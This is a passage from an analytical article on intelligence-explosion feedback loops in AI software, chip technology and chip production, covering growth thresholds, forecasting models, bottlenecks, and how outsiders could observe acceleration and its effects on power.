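| Software and chip technology | 75% | 83% |
| All three | 90% | 97% |

All the paper's figures are judgements, not calculated from a formula. Davidson and Houlden's simulation from the same year gave about 60% for software, so differences of ten percentage points mean little.

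If the loops were independent, the combined probabilities should be even higher than those in the last column, because the rule also counts cases in which no single loop is strong enough but the total is. The figures are lower because errors in the three estimates are expected to go in the same direction. If extra computation doesn't make AI more intelligent, both chip loops are weaker than estimated. If extra intelligence doesn't speed up research, perhaps because experiments already limit many fields, all three loops are weaker. This correlation makes both very fast acceleration and no acceleration more likely than independent errors would.

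It also explains why the probability is only 75%. The central estimates are about 1.2 for software and 4 for chip technology, which add up to 5.2, and ordinary measurement error would rarely bring that total below 1. Most of the remaining 25% must reflect doubt about whether past returns to human research are a good guide to the returns from AI researchers. Adding another loop does little to remove that doubt, because its estimate also relies on human research.

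### When two fields help each other

Davidson and colleagues' 2026 working paper replaces the informal rule with an innovation network, in which progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive. Two fields are enough to show how it works. Suppose that technology A helps research on technology B, and B helps research on A:

growth rate of A = B<sup>p</sup> / A<sup>β<sub>A</sub></sup>

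growth rate of B = A<sup>q</sup> / B<sup>β<sub>B</sub></sup>

The exponents p and q measure the spillovers between the fields, and the two βs measure how quickly each field's own problems get harder. Neither technology helps its own research, so if the other stood still, its growth would slow down. But growth accelerates if

p × q > β<sub>A</sub> × β<sub>B</sub>

If both βs are 0.5 and both spillovers are 0.6, each growth rate rises by 7% by the time both technologies have doubled, because 2<sup>0.6 − 0.5</sup> ≈ 1.07. With spillovers of 0.4, each would fall by 7%.

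Because the spillovers multiply, a strong link in one direction can make up for a weak one in the other. If p is 1.2 and q is 0.3, their product is 0.36 and growth still accelerates, with A improving about twice as fast as B. If q is zero, there is no loop, however much B helps A.

The addition rule is a special case. AI researchers in both fields run on the same effective compute, so each technology helps its own research as well as the other field's. When we put that workforce into the Jones equation for both fields, the condition for acceleration becomes

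λ<sub>software</sub>/β<sub>software</sub> + λ<sub>chips</sub>/β<sub>chips</sub> > 1

and the two ratios are the r values.

### The full condition

The working paper also covers partial automation and the rest of the economy. If f is the share of tasks that AI performs in a sector, growth becomes explosive in the paper's calibration when

1 × f<sub>software</sub> + 5 × f<sub>hardware</sub> + 0.53 × f<sub>general research</sub> + 1 × f<sub>output</sub> > 1

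"Software" and "hardware" here mean research on software and hardware, and "output" means the production of goods and services. General research raises productivity in the rest of the economy.

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write that the condition depends only on labour's share of income, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each field, and how much of each sector AI has automated. We can see where the weights come from by following a 1% increase in AI labour through the economy.

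If AI does f% of the tasks in software research, total software research effort rises by f%. With an r of 1, software eventually improves by f% too. With an r of 5, hardware improves by 5f%.

Suppose labour earns 60% of income in the production of goods. If AI increases labour by f%, output first rises by 0.6f%. Some of the extra output pays for more machines, which raise output again, for a total gain of 0.6f/0.6, or f%. The same adjustment applies to general research. An r of about 0.32 for the economy as a whole, which fits the data of Bloom and colleagues, becomes 0.32/0.6, or about 0.53.

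Higher output pays for more chips, better hardware makes each chip more powerful, and better software gets more AI labour from the same computing power. The increase in AI labour is therefore the sum of the four terms. If that sum is more than the initial 1%, the next round is bigger.

If AI automates the same share of tasks in several sectors, that share has to exceed a threshold of 1 divided by the sum of the sectors' weights.

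| Where AI automates tasks | Sum of weights | Share of tasks at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 100% |
| Hardware research | 5 | 20% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
| All research | 6.53 | 15% |
| Production of goods and services | 1 | 100% |
| Production and general research | 1.53 | 65% |
| Every sector | 7.53 | 13% |

General research can't reach the threshold alone, since full automation would contribute only 0.53. Software research reaches it only at 100% automation, and growth is then only exponential because r is exactly 1. If r for software were 1.2, automating 83% of its tasks would be enough, but at 0.7 even full automation would fall short without a contribution from another sector.

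The low thresholds depend mainly on the value of 5 for hardware. With the pessimistic but defensible value of 1.1 from the discussion of chip technology, the threshold rises from 17% to 48% for software and hardware together, and from 13% to 28% for every sector.

According to the column, automating a hardware research task matters "about ten times" as much as automating a task in the production of final goods. Under the weights in the condition, it matters only five times as much. Ten is close to the ratio of the hardware research weight to the general research weight, which is 5/0.53, or about 9.4.

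The 13% threshold requires AI to do that share of the work in every sector, including chip research, factories and services. AI already writes most of the code at some companies, but this doesn't imply that an explosion should have begun, because software has a small weight. Even if AI did 80% of all software research and nothing elsewhere, the total would be 0.8.

Growth would also speed up well before the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks in every sector would double the economy's long-run growth rate. The simple derivation above gives about 7%. In that derivation, growth is 3.6 times as fast at 10% automation and about 9 times as fast at 12%. An economy just below 13% could therefore look much like one just above it. Davidson and colleagues say that an explosion just above the threshold might still take many decades.

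### The six-year date

In the paper's headline case, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. The condition gives

1 + 5 × 0.05 + 0.53 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.33

Full software automation brings growth exactly to the threshold, and the small amount of automation elsewhere pushes it over. Hardware research accounts for about three-quarters of the excess. Without hardware research, the total would be 1.08.

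In Davidson and colleagues' simulation of this case, a singularity arrives within six years. The condition alone doesn't determine the timing, so the simulation also uses starting growth rates of 110% a year for software and 37% for hardware.

The 110% only makes sense as a logarithmic rate, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so software efficiency triples each year. This fits the column's statement that the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year, and Cunningham and colleagues use the same value. As an ordinary percentage, 110% would mean only 2.1-fold growth a year. The distinction matters less for hardware, where 37% means 1.45-fold growth a year as a logarithmic rate and 1.37-fold as an ordinary percentage.

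Investment doesn't appear in the threshold condition either, but it has a large effect on the date, and the simulation assumes high investment rates. If each dollar buys 1.45 times as much computing power as the year before, buyers would have to increase their spending by 38% a year for the amount of computing power sold to double annually. They spent $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, so six years later they would be spending about $1.35 trillion, or a little over 1% of today's world output. That is a large but not impossible amount. Faster growth in computing power would require much more.

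A rough version of the simulation shows why the explosion is so fast. With an r of 1 and no parallelization penalty, better software adds just enough researchers to offset the increasing difficulty of the problems, so the growth rate of software depends only on computing power. If computing power doubles every year, so does that growth rate. Software that initially improves at a rate of 3-fold per year would then improve about 5-fold in the first year and 117-fold over the first two. After 4.3 years, it would be 10<sup>13</sup> times as efficient as it was initially.

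That is all the improvement Forethought thinks software has left. By then, AI labour would have grown about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup>-fold. But AI does only 5% of the tasks in hardware research, so total effort there would have risen only about 5-fold. In this rough version, software therefore reaches its ceiling before the feedback through the other sectors becomes strong. Growth before the ceiling would still be extraordinary, so the simulation is better evidence for a few years of very fast software progress than for what happens at the end of them. The singularity would also require instant feedback, which Ord's argument about cycle times rules out.

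### Chips as an investment

Forethought's three loops don't correspond exactly to the terms of the 2026 condition. The model has no separate term for producing chips. The number of chips grows because the economy spends part of its output on them, so chip production is part of the economic feedback loop.

Robots that build fabs would count towards the automation of output, as would robots that build houses. If AI did all the work of producing goods and services, that term alone would equal 1, which matches the robot economy described earlier. Automating general research as well would add 0.53, because technology would also improve. The closest equivalent of a fully automated chip-production loop therefore has a strength of 1.53, which supports Forethought's view that this loop is above the threshold if robots can do everything.

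The economy-wide term would not capture well a scenario in which robots learned to build fabs before they could do most other jobs. Chips are a small part of world output, so automating their production would hardly raise f<sub>output</sub>. It could still make chips much cheaper, so that a dollar of investment bought more computation. In the model, this would look more like hardware progress than automation of output.

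As in the earlier fleet examples, better hardware affects only newly bought chips in this model. The resulting delay doesn't change the threshold, because old chips eventually become a negligible part of a growing stock, but it does change the date. The years it takes to build a fab, which the threshold condition also leaves out, would change the date too.

### Bottlenecks and fixed inputs

The 13% threshold relies on Davidson and colleagues' convenient assumption that tasks combine according to a Cobb–Douglas function, which has an elasticity of substitution of 1. If AI does 13% of the tasks, a 1% increase in AI labour raises output by 0.13%, however much AI labour there already is.

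If tasks are complements, AI's contribution shrinks as AI labour becomes plentiful. The paper calls this "endogenous dampening" and describes it as an important feature of AI economics. It cites the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, who argue that weak links among complementary tasks could restrain an explosion.

Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, and AI now produces 100 times as much on each of its tasks while people produce as much as before on theirs. The table shows how much output then rises when AI does 1% more work.

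| Share of tasks that AI does | Gain from 1% more AI work at first | Gain once AI does 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 0.08% |
| 99% | 0.99% | 0.5% |

At that point, AI would have to do about 94% of the tasks in every sector to stay at the threshold, rather than 13%. If AI produced 10,000 times as much on each task, it would have to do 99.93% of them.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In this example, the share of tasks left to people has to shrink about as quickly as AI's output per task grows. This is demanding because the last tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate. It may be easier to achieve in software research, which has no physical work, than across the whole economy. The answer depends on how quickly automation spreads, but the basic condition takes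 automation as given.

Inputs that nobody can produce, such as land, are less of a problem. Suppose their owners earn 10% of income, workers earn 60% and owners of machines earn 30%. The same derivation then lowers the weight for output from 1 to 0.86 and the weight for general research from 0.53 to 0.46. But the threshold for automating every sector rises only from 13% to 14%, and the total in the headline case falls from 1.33 to 1.32.

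If a tenth of the inputs to research were also fixed, the weight for software would fall to 0.9 and the weight for hardware to 4.5. Fully automating software research alone would then fall short of the threshold, but the headline case would still exceed it, at 1.19.

### What other models let grow

Earlier and later models include different loops. The Full Takeoff Model, which underlies Davidson's 2023 report, has separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, their output determines the capital, computing power and automation at the start of the next period, while human labour and general productivity follow paths set outside the model.

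The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* describe separate loops in this framework, including one where AI's economic impact attracts investment and another where AI speeds up hardware progress and makes computation cheaper. Forethought's later scheme has a chip production loop in place of the investment loop.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) also covers software research, hardware research and investment. It adds limits on hardware efficiency, as well as adjustment costs that make it more expensive to expand quickly. In its standard version, an imaginary planner with perfect foresight decides how much the economy saves and how much of that goes into AI. The planner may invest much earlier than real investors would, because they don't know what AI will be able to do. An optional version replaces the planner's foresight with beliefs that change as evidence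 arrives.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) focuses on software research, which it splits into coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing, designing and interpreting experiments. Improvements in taste alone can accelerate progress if better AI improves taste faster than new ideas get harder to find. This condition is another form of the comparison between λ and β. A developer's chip supply can grow in the model, and that growth can slow, but AI doesn't affect chip research or production.

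The model by Cunningham and colleagues starts with a fixed supply of chips. In an extended version, AI raises output, which pays for more computation and data.

| Model | What grows through feedback | What follows an outside path, stays fixed or is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | Software, hardware efficiency, capital, computing power, automation | Human labour and general productivity |
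| *GATE*, 2025 | Software, hardware efficiency, investment in chips and other capital, automation | The set of tasks is fixed, and technology outside AI doesn't improve |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Software, automation of coding, research taste | The supply of chips follows an outside path, and AI-driven chip research, chip production and wider automation are missing |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, basic version | Algorithms and AI capability | Human labour, computing power and data |
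| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, economic version | The same, plus computing power and data | Human labour is fixed, and better chips and more chips count as the same thing |
| Davidson and colleagues, 2026 | Software, hardware, general productivity, number of chips | Human labour and, in the basic condition, the automation shares |

The weights in the 2026 condition show roughly how much each omission matters. Leaving out AI's effect on general research, as Davidson's earlier model and *GATE* do, raises the threshold for automating every other sector only from 13% to 14%. Leaving out hardware research raises it to 40%. A model that leaves out both hardware and the wider economy requires full software automation and an r above 1, so its forecast depends heavily on r, one of the least certain numbers in the field.

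Results also depend on the inputs. With Davidson's original settings, the Full Takeoff Model predicted human-level AI in 2040. AI Futures Project reports that computing power and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected, and that updated inputs move the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. *GATE*'s median settings give 2034.

A model can predict rapid change without many feedback loops. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, and assumes that computing power keeps growing at its current rate. In its median run, AI does more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. In most runs, AI becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035. Because the supply of chips keeps growing independently of the software loop, the result doesn't show what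 software progress could achieve with a fixed stock of chips.

### Adding revenue to the software loop

The economic version of Cunningham's model allows a rough estimate of how much the money from AI adds to the software loop. Cunningham and colleagues add the strengths of three loops: one through algorithms, one in which output pays for training compute and data, and one in which output pays for research compute. Progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. They don't calculate the total, because it requires five more quantities that nobody has measured well, but they point out that "output" can mean the revenue of a single AI company.

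Their earlier estimate of 9% a point, against a threshold of 15%, gives the loop through algorithms about 0.6 of the required strength. For the loop through training compute, suppose that software efficiency grows 3-fold a year and training compute 5-fold, so effective compute grows 15-fold. They cite revenue growth of about 3-fold a year, which on a logarithmic scale is 0.4 times the growth in effective compute. If better models caused all the growth in revenue, and spending on chips rose in proportion to revenue, this loop would have a strength of about 0.4. The two loops add up to about 1.0, even before counting the extra computation for research.

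This total is almost certainly too high. Revenue also grows when more customers adopt existing models, and Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors, not customers, pay for most of the laboratories' spending. But the calculation shows that a software loop well below the threshold could be part of an accelerating system for a while.

Growth at that rate could not last long without transforming the economy. AI Futures Project extrapolated the revenue of frontier AI companies from about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. The extrapolated revenue reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031, not far below today's world output. For revenue to keep growing after that, the whole economy would have to grow much faster, so the condition would have to hold for the economy as well as for one company.

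AI Futures Project's model leaves out hardware research, hardware production and automation in the wider economy. This is one of the main reasons Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, forecasts a faster takeoff than it does. With his preferred settings, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff, and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60% in his overall forecast. Another of his main reasons is that AI companies with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. He raises the three-year figure more because the hardware loops take longer to deliver results. He expects those loops to matter most if research taste can't sustain acceleration alone.

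## What goes wrong in forecasts that merge the loops?

Formal models keep software and hardware in separate equations, but public forecasts often combine them into a single speed of "AI progress". This does little harm while software and chips both follow their recent trends. Once AI speeds up one but not the other, readers need to know which one the forecast speed describes.

### Speeding up chips by accident

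In the round figures used earlier, software improves 3-fold a year and chips contribute another 3.36-fold, so effective compute grows about 10-fold a year. Suppose automated researchers then make software progress ten times as fast, while fabs still deliver chips at the old rate. In one year, software improves by a factor of 3<sup>10</sup>, or about 59,000, and effective compute grows by 59,000 × 3.36, or about 200,000 (5.3 orders of magnitude). A forecaster who applies the same speedup to the merged rate gets 10<sup>10</sup>, or 10 orders of magnitude, and overestimates effective compute at the end of the year by a factor of about 50,000.

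The error in speed is much smaller than the error in effective compute, which becomes enormous only because growth compounds. Software accounts for about 48% of the recent growth on a logarithmic scale, so making software progress ten times as fast makes overall progress 0.48 × 10 + 0.52, or 5.3 times as fast. However large the software speed-up, the merged figure for speed is never much more than twice the correct one.

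Chan and colleagues blur the distinction between software progress and overall AI progress in their September 2026 paper. They write in the main text that, under certain conditions, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about 1.5 years, after which a year's worth of progress would take about five weeks. Their supplementary calculation covers only software quality, which starts by doubling every 4.5 months. Five weeks is correct for a year's worth of software progress, but a year's worth of progress that also includes the usual growth in chips would take about eight weeks. They define their measure openly in the supplement, so the problem is not the calculation but the wording of the main text, which more people will repeat than will read the supplement.

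METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* has a similar ambiguity. It describes economic models in which automated research compresses "many years of progress at the current rate" into months. Progress at the current rate comes partly from adding many new chips. Matching five years of that progress with a fixed stock of chips would require more than ten years' worth of software progress at its usual rate. Davidson and Houlden avoid the problem by converting explicitly between years of overall progress and years of software progress.

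### Chip returns on a software timetable

Returns to research are higher in chip technology than in software, but software has the shorter delay. A forecaster who combines the higher returns with the shorter delay is modeling a loop that doesn't exist.

Suppose chip technology has an r of 4 (with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.15), and its first doubling would take three months if feedback were instant. With instant feedback, ten doublings would take less than 11 months. But if better chips take a year to reach the data centres that run the AI engineers, the engineers have only the computing power that designs from a year earlier provide. They finish designing the tenth doubling after about two and a half years, and the chips arrive a year after that.

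No prominent forecast seems to make this error outright. The closest is the six-year singularity in the simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, which gives hardware research a weight of 5 but includes no delay for building fabs. Leaving out this delay matters more near the end of the six years than at the start, because software supplies most of the early growth. Ord's argument about generation times applies here too.

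A forecast of fast chip progress could still be justified. If a software explosion came first, the resulting AI might find much quicker ways to make chips. The forecaster would have to explain which manufacturing steps get shorter and by how much.

### A shortage of chips can end

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an older sceptical essay, argues that every feedback loop eventually meets a limiting factor. Smartphone sales grew explosively until the market was saturated around 2015, and an invasive species spreads until it has covered the available territory. AI may have a similar limiting factor, and computing hardware is one candidate.

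The essay hedges its claims with "might" and "may", and its argument works well for software on a fixed stock of chips. It works less well for AI progress as a whole, because the chip technology and chip production loops produce computing hardware, whereas an invasive species can't make more territory.

In the earlier example, where researchers and chips are complements with an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers can only double total research effort on a fixed stock of chips. But this cap rises in proportion to the stock. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the cap would be about 31 times the original research effort after three years. A compute bottleneck of this kind is therefore a strong argument against an explosion within months, but a weak one against an explosion over a decade.

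Chan and colleagues distinguish between these two conclusions. They treat experiment compute as a possible bottleneck for software, but add that AI-driven hardware improvements, through both chip design and robots that automate chip production, could make an explosion more likely.

More chips won't remove every bottleneck, though. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* questions whether AI can generate enough of its own training data outside fields like mathematics and coding. Extra chips can run more simulated environments, in which a model may practise a task billions of times, but they can't supply real-world data on how a new drug affects patients or how a customer reacts to a bad decision. If software progress came to depend on such data, more chips would help much less.

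*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes a software explosion less likely. Extending the conclusion to all three loops would also require showing that cheaper chips and higher AI revenue can't keep up with the rising cost of research.

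Sceptics have merged the loops in another way, by treating machine design as a single activity. A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, compares machine design to chess, where the returns to extra computation diminish quickly. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, its growth over a time T is only about T log T, barely faster than a straight line. The author admits that nobody can know whether machine design is like this, but finds it very plausible.

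It may be true of some kinds of design. Chess programs had the lowest returns of the four kinds of software in Eth and Davidson's data, with an r of 0.8, but the unadjusted figure for chips is about 5, so chess is a poor guide to machine design as a whole. Even if every kind of design had returns like those in chess, a second fab would still double the output of an existing chip without any new design work.

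### What a benchmark jump can show

Suppose a new model scores 13 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than its predecessor. That gain corresponds to about 7 times as much effective compute, according to the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use. If the developer trained both models with the same amount of compute, its software improved about 7-fold. If it used 5 times as much compute for the new model, its software improved only about 1.5-fold. The score is the same in both cases, so a forecaster can't tell from the score alone how strong the software loop is.

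Anthropic had acknowledged that its pace of advancement could be twice that of 2024–2025. In *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, Woodhouse infers that, if so, the company has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement. But the wording of Anthropic's policy is stricter. In the filing for its planned share sale, quoted in *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, the company said it might imminently meet its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Woodhouse's inference is too quick because a doubled pace is evidence of acceleration but doesn't show whether AI caused it.

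In its assessment, METR guesses that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. However, according to the extracts that Mowshowitz quotes, METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI's share has therefore changed over time, and one number for the whole period would be misleading.

*Iron Makes Iron* also reports objections from sceptics, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. Some objected to the lack of public data, and some observed that Anthropic's spending on computing power seems to be growing even faster than its capabilities. METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration, which partly answers the second objection. But a company also buys computing power to run experiments and AI researchers, and both can speed up software research. If that spending grew unusually fast,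 some of the gain that looks like a stronger software loop came from buying more chips.

The same problem affects earlier accelerations. Epoch AI found that, on three of four measures, two straight lines fitted progress best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Over the same few months, though, developers began using more computation to run models and more reinforcement learning to train them.

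Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is a good example of how to read such data. He thinks Claude Mythos could be the start of an acceleration, but points out that it was a single data point. The jump could also have come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic might not be able to sustain.

A cleaner test would train models with old and new methods on the same amount of computation. That would measure how much software had improved, but researchers would still need to work out how much of the improvement came from AI.

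### What gets lost when the loops are kept apart

Separating the loops can also lead to mistakes, because progress in one field helps research in another. For example, even if the software self-improvement loop has only 0.1 to 0.2 of the strength it would need to sustain itself, as Naam estimates, something dramatic could still happen before it gets much stronger.

The condition from the previous section suggests otherwise. If the software loop contributes 0.2, the other sectors have to contribute the remaining 0.8. At a weight of 5 for hardware research, AI could supply that by doing 16% of the tasks there. At the more cautious weight of 1.1, it would have to do 73%. This calculation is rough because Naam's model and the 2026 model measure different things, but it shows why we can't judge the whole system by the software loop alone.

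How much the loops help each other also depends on what extra chips are good for. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do (capability) from how much it produces per unit of computation on those tasks (efficiency). Standard models merge the two, so they imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper treats this as implausible.

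In those terms, a chip loop that only runs more copies of the same AI adds more students. The extra copies would help much less than the addition rule implies if progress depended on tasks that no copy can do. Larger training runs might produce an AI that can do those tasks, so the strength of the spillover depends on how developers use the chips.

A forecaster should combine the loops to judge whether progress will accelerate at all. Judging when it will accelerate requires separating them, because hardware research counts towards the threshold for acceleration even though the new chips come into use years later.

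### Gradual, bumpy and rapid

Forethought describes three scenarios that it finds fairly plausible.

| | Gradual | Bumpy | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | Software and chip technology can't accelerate progress, even together | Software accelerates progress by itself | Software accelerates progress by itself |
| Size of the software explosion | None | About 3 orders of magnitude, then a slowdown | At least 6 orders of magnitude, within months |
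| Delays in the chip loops | Long at first | Long at first | Much shorter, because of what the new AI invents |
| What follows | A full-stack explosion that starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and eventually doubles effective compute in months or less | Chip loops that start somewhat slowly and later become extremely fast | Chip loops that start very quickly, before software has noticeably slowed |

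The bumpy and rapid scenarios can differ even if they assume the same software ceiling. Under Davidson and Houlden's rule for how r falls, with room for 11 orders of magnitude of improvement, software accelerates over the first 3 if r starts at about 1.4, and over the first 6 if it starts at 2.2. Different ceilings can produce the same difference. If r starts at 2, software accelerates over the first 3 orders of magnitude with a ceiling of 6, and over the first 6 with a ceiling of 12. Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 produces less acceleration than either scenario.

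Delays also affect what happens to the chip loops. Even a very large software explosion would be followed by a wait if the new AI couldn't find faster ways to build and equip fabs. In the bumpy scenario, if software stopped improving during that wait and chips grew only at their recent rate, effective compute would grow about 3.4-fold a year, which is slower than before the explosion. Many people would probably conclude that AI had reached its limits, just as the chip loops were speeding up.

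Forethought doesn't give probabilities for the scenarios, but we can derive them from its earlier odds of acceleration, 50%, 75% and 90%, which leave aside human obstacles. If we assume that adding a loop never prevents acceleration, subtracting each figure from the next gives the following breakdown.

| What it takes for progress to accelerate | Implied probability | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 50% | Bumpy or rapid |
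| Software and chip technology | 25% | None of the three |
| All three loops | 15% | Gradual |
| Nothing is enough | 10% | None of the three |

None of the three scenarios describes the explosion in the second row, which needs better chips but no robot-built fabs, even though it has a quarter of the probability. It would probably look like the gradual scenario but start earlier, because it depends on chip generations rather than construction.

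Forethought also notes that people have done little strategic thinking about the gradual and bumpy scenarios, in which strongly superhuman AI arrives only after long delays and industrial expansion. The forecasts that get the most attention are about the software loop.

### Which loops the public debate is about

*AI 2027* is mainly a forecast about software. Transformer describes the order of events in such scenarios, which resembles that of the earlier essay *Situational Awareness*. In these scenarios, AI becomes good enough at coding and research to automate its own development. It then generates training data and practice environments for its successors, which learn as many new skills from little human data as they would with a better learning algorithm. Work in the rest of the economy changes later, and AI that can transform the world arrives less than a year after research is automated.

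The table places several other arguments alongside it.

| Forecast or argument | Loops it mainly concerns | Position |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Software first, physical work later | Software research alone can produce superhuman AI within months |
| Chan and colleagues | Software, with hardware as a further route | An explosion is possible and deserves urgent preparation |
| Naam | AI research | The loop is 5 to 10 times too weak |
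| Garicano and Imas | AI research and its cost | Diminishing returns make an explosion less likely |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | Software, hardware research and the wider economy | Modest automation across many sectors can be enough |
| Binder | Production | Robots could double output about once a year |

Naam and *AI 2027* disagree about automated AI research, while some of the other positions only appear to conflict. By Naam's account, *AI 2027* implied that by July 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take people about 11 hours. That is about 44 times as long as the 15-minute research tasks at which OpenAI's models achieved the same success rate. He concedes that the two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable, so 44 is only a rough measure of the gap.

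Naam and Binder could both be right, because a weak software loop is compatible with robots that rapidly build more robots. Naam also disagrees with Chan and colleagues less than their headlines suggest. Both sides think productivity gains from AI haven't yet reached the threshold, but Chan and colleagues, unlike Naam, expect newer systems to reach it soon.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument is also about software. According to the Noahpinion post, he thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI suddenly became very good, where enormous persistence yields many results that people had missed. This is plausible for ideas that a laboratory can test quickly, but it applies poorly to chip technology, because persistence doesn't shorten the wait for a test wafer from the fab.

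### Who would lead each explosion

A software explosion would favour whoever already owns the most AI chips and the best algorithms. Forethought thinks it would most likely happen in the United States, where most of the chips and leading developers are, and could concentrate power in one country or even one company.

If progress also required better chips, the owners of the semiconductor supply chain would gain indirect power. Forethought lists Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as allies the United States would depend on. A full-stack explosion would also involve mining, construction and energy, so countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, would have a larger role. Forethought suggests that authoritarian countries might have an advantage over democracies in expanding quickly.

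Which country leads in chips depends on how long the explosion lasts. Suppose country A has 70 AI chips for every 30 in country B, but B doubles its stock every year while A's grows 1.4-fold. A keeps a large lead through a six-month software explosion, but in one that lasts several years, B overtakes A after about 2.4 years. A forecaster who expects an explosion lasting months should therefore look at who owns chips now, while one who expects a decade of industrial growth should look at who can build more.

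### What outsiders could see

The software loop is the hardest to observe because it runs inside a few companies that use their newest systems internally before releasing them. The Indian Express reports that METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic that had finished training between July and October 2026. Without these models, the case for a lasting acceleration is much weaker. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at the public models could reasonably have concluded that Mythos was a one-time jump and that the trend did not change afterward.

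The companies' own reports are an incomplete substitute. After comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR had earlier judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, concedes in the statement carried by ETV Bharat that outsiders and policymakers struggle to get a strong sense of the rate of progress.

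Chan and colleagues want governments to consider standard reporting requirements. Companies would disclose how much of their research is done by AI, how fast algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. The spending figures would help researchers estimate r. Chan and colleagues also suggest placing independent auditors inside companies, and compare this to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stationing inspectors at power plants. Forethought's podcast episode on bottlenecks argues for publishing the data, and describes a software explosion as harder to govern than one that needs new chips and factories.

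Chip technology is easier to follow than software. Companies guard their designs, but a new chip has to pass through several firms, and buyers can test it. Chip production is the most visible, because anyone who sees a new fab being built has years of warning. Data centres are visible too, but one used to design better AI looks the same from the outside as one used to answer customers' questions.

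### Objections about power

The feedback loops are less closely linked to power than Forethought's summary suggests. One objection is that rivals may catch up quickly. Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power, and cite a May 2026 estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by four months.

How much a four-month gap matters depends on the speed of progress. If effective compute grows 10-fold a year, the gap is about 2-fold, but at the 5.3 orders of magnitude a year from the merged-rate example, it is almost 60-fold. The true lag is also longer if the leader's best models are unreleased, and a leader would have good reason not to release them during an explosion.

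A better objection is that a lead in AI isn't automatically a lead in anything else. Chan and colleagues note that even AI far beyond human ability might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval all take time. A company that won a software explosion would still need other people's factories to make most of what its AI invented, so the owners of industry would have some bargaining power even in the most concentrated case. Chan and colleagues also list the danger that a rival government might threaten or attack the leader before the lead became decisive.

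The slower explosions wouldn't necessarily spread power widely either. The semiconductor supply chain crosses many countries, but some steps have only one supplier. ASML's monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines gives the Netherlands a potential veto, since even a country with cheap energy and quick building permits can't make the most advanced chips without them. If a software explosion had already happened, as in the rapid scenario, the winner could enter the industrial phase with the best AI for running robots and designing fabs. Factory owners in many countries might then depend on one company's AI, and ownership of the factories would be a poor guide to who was in control.
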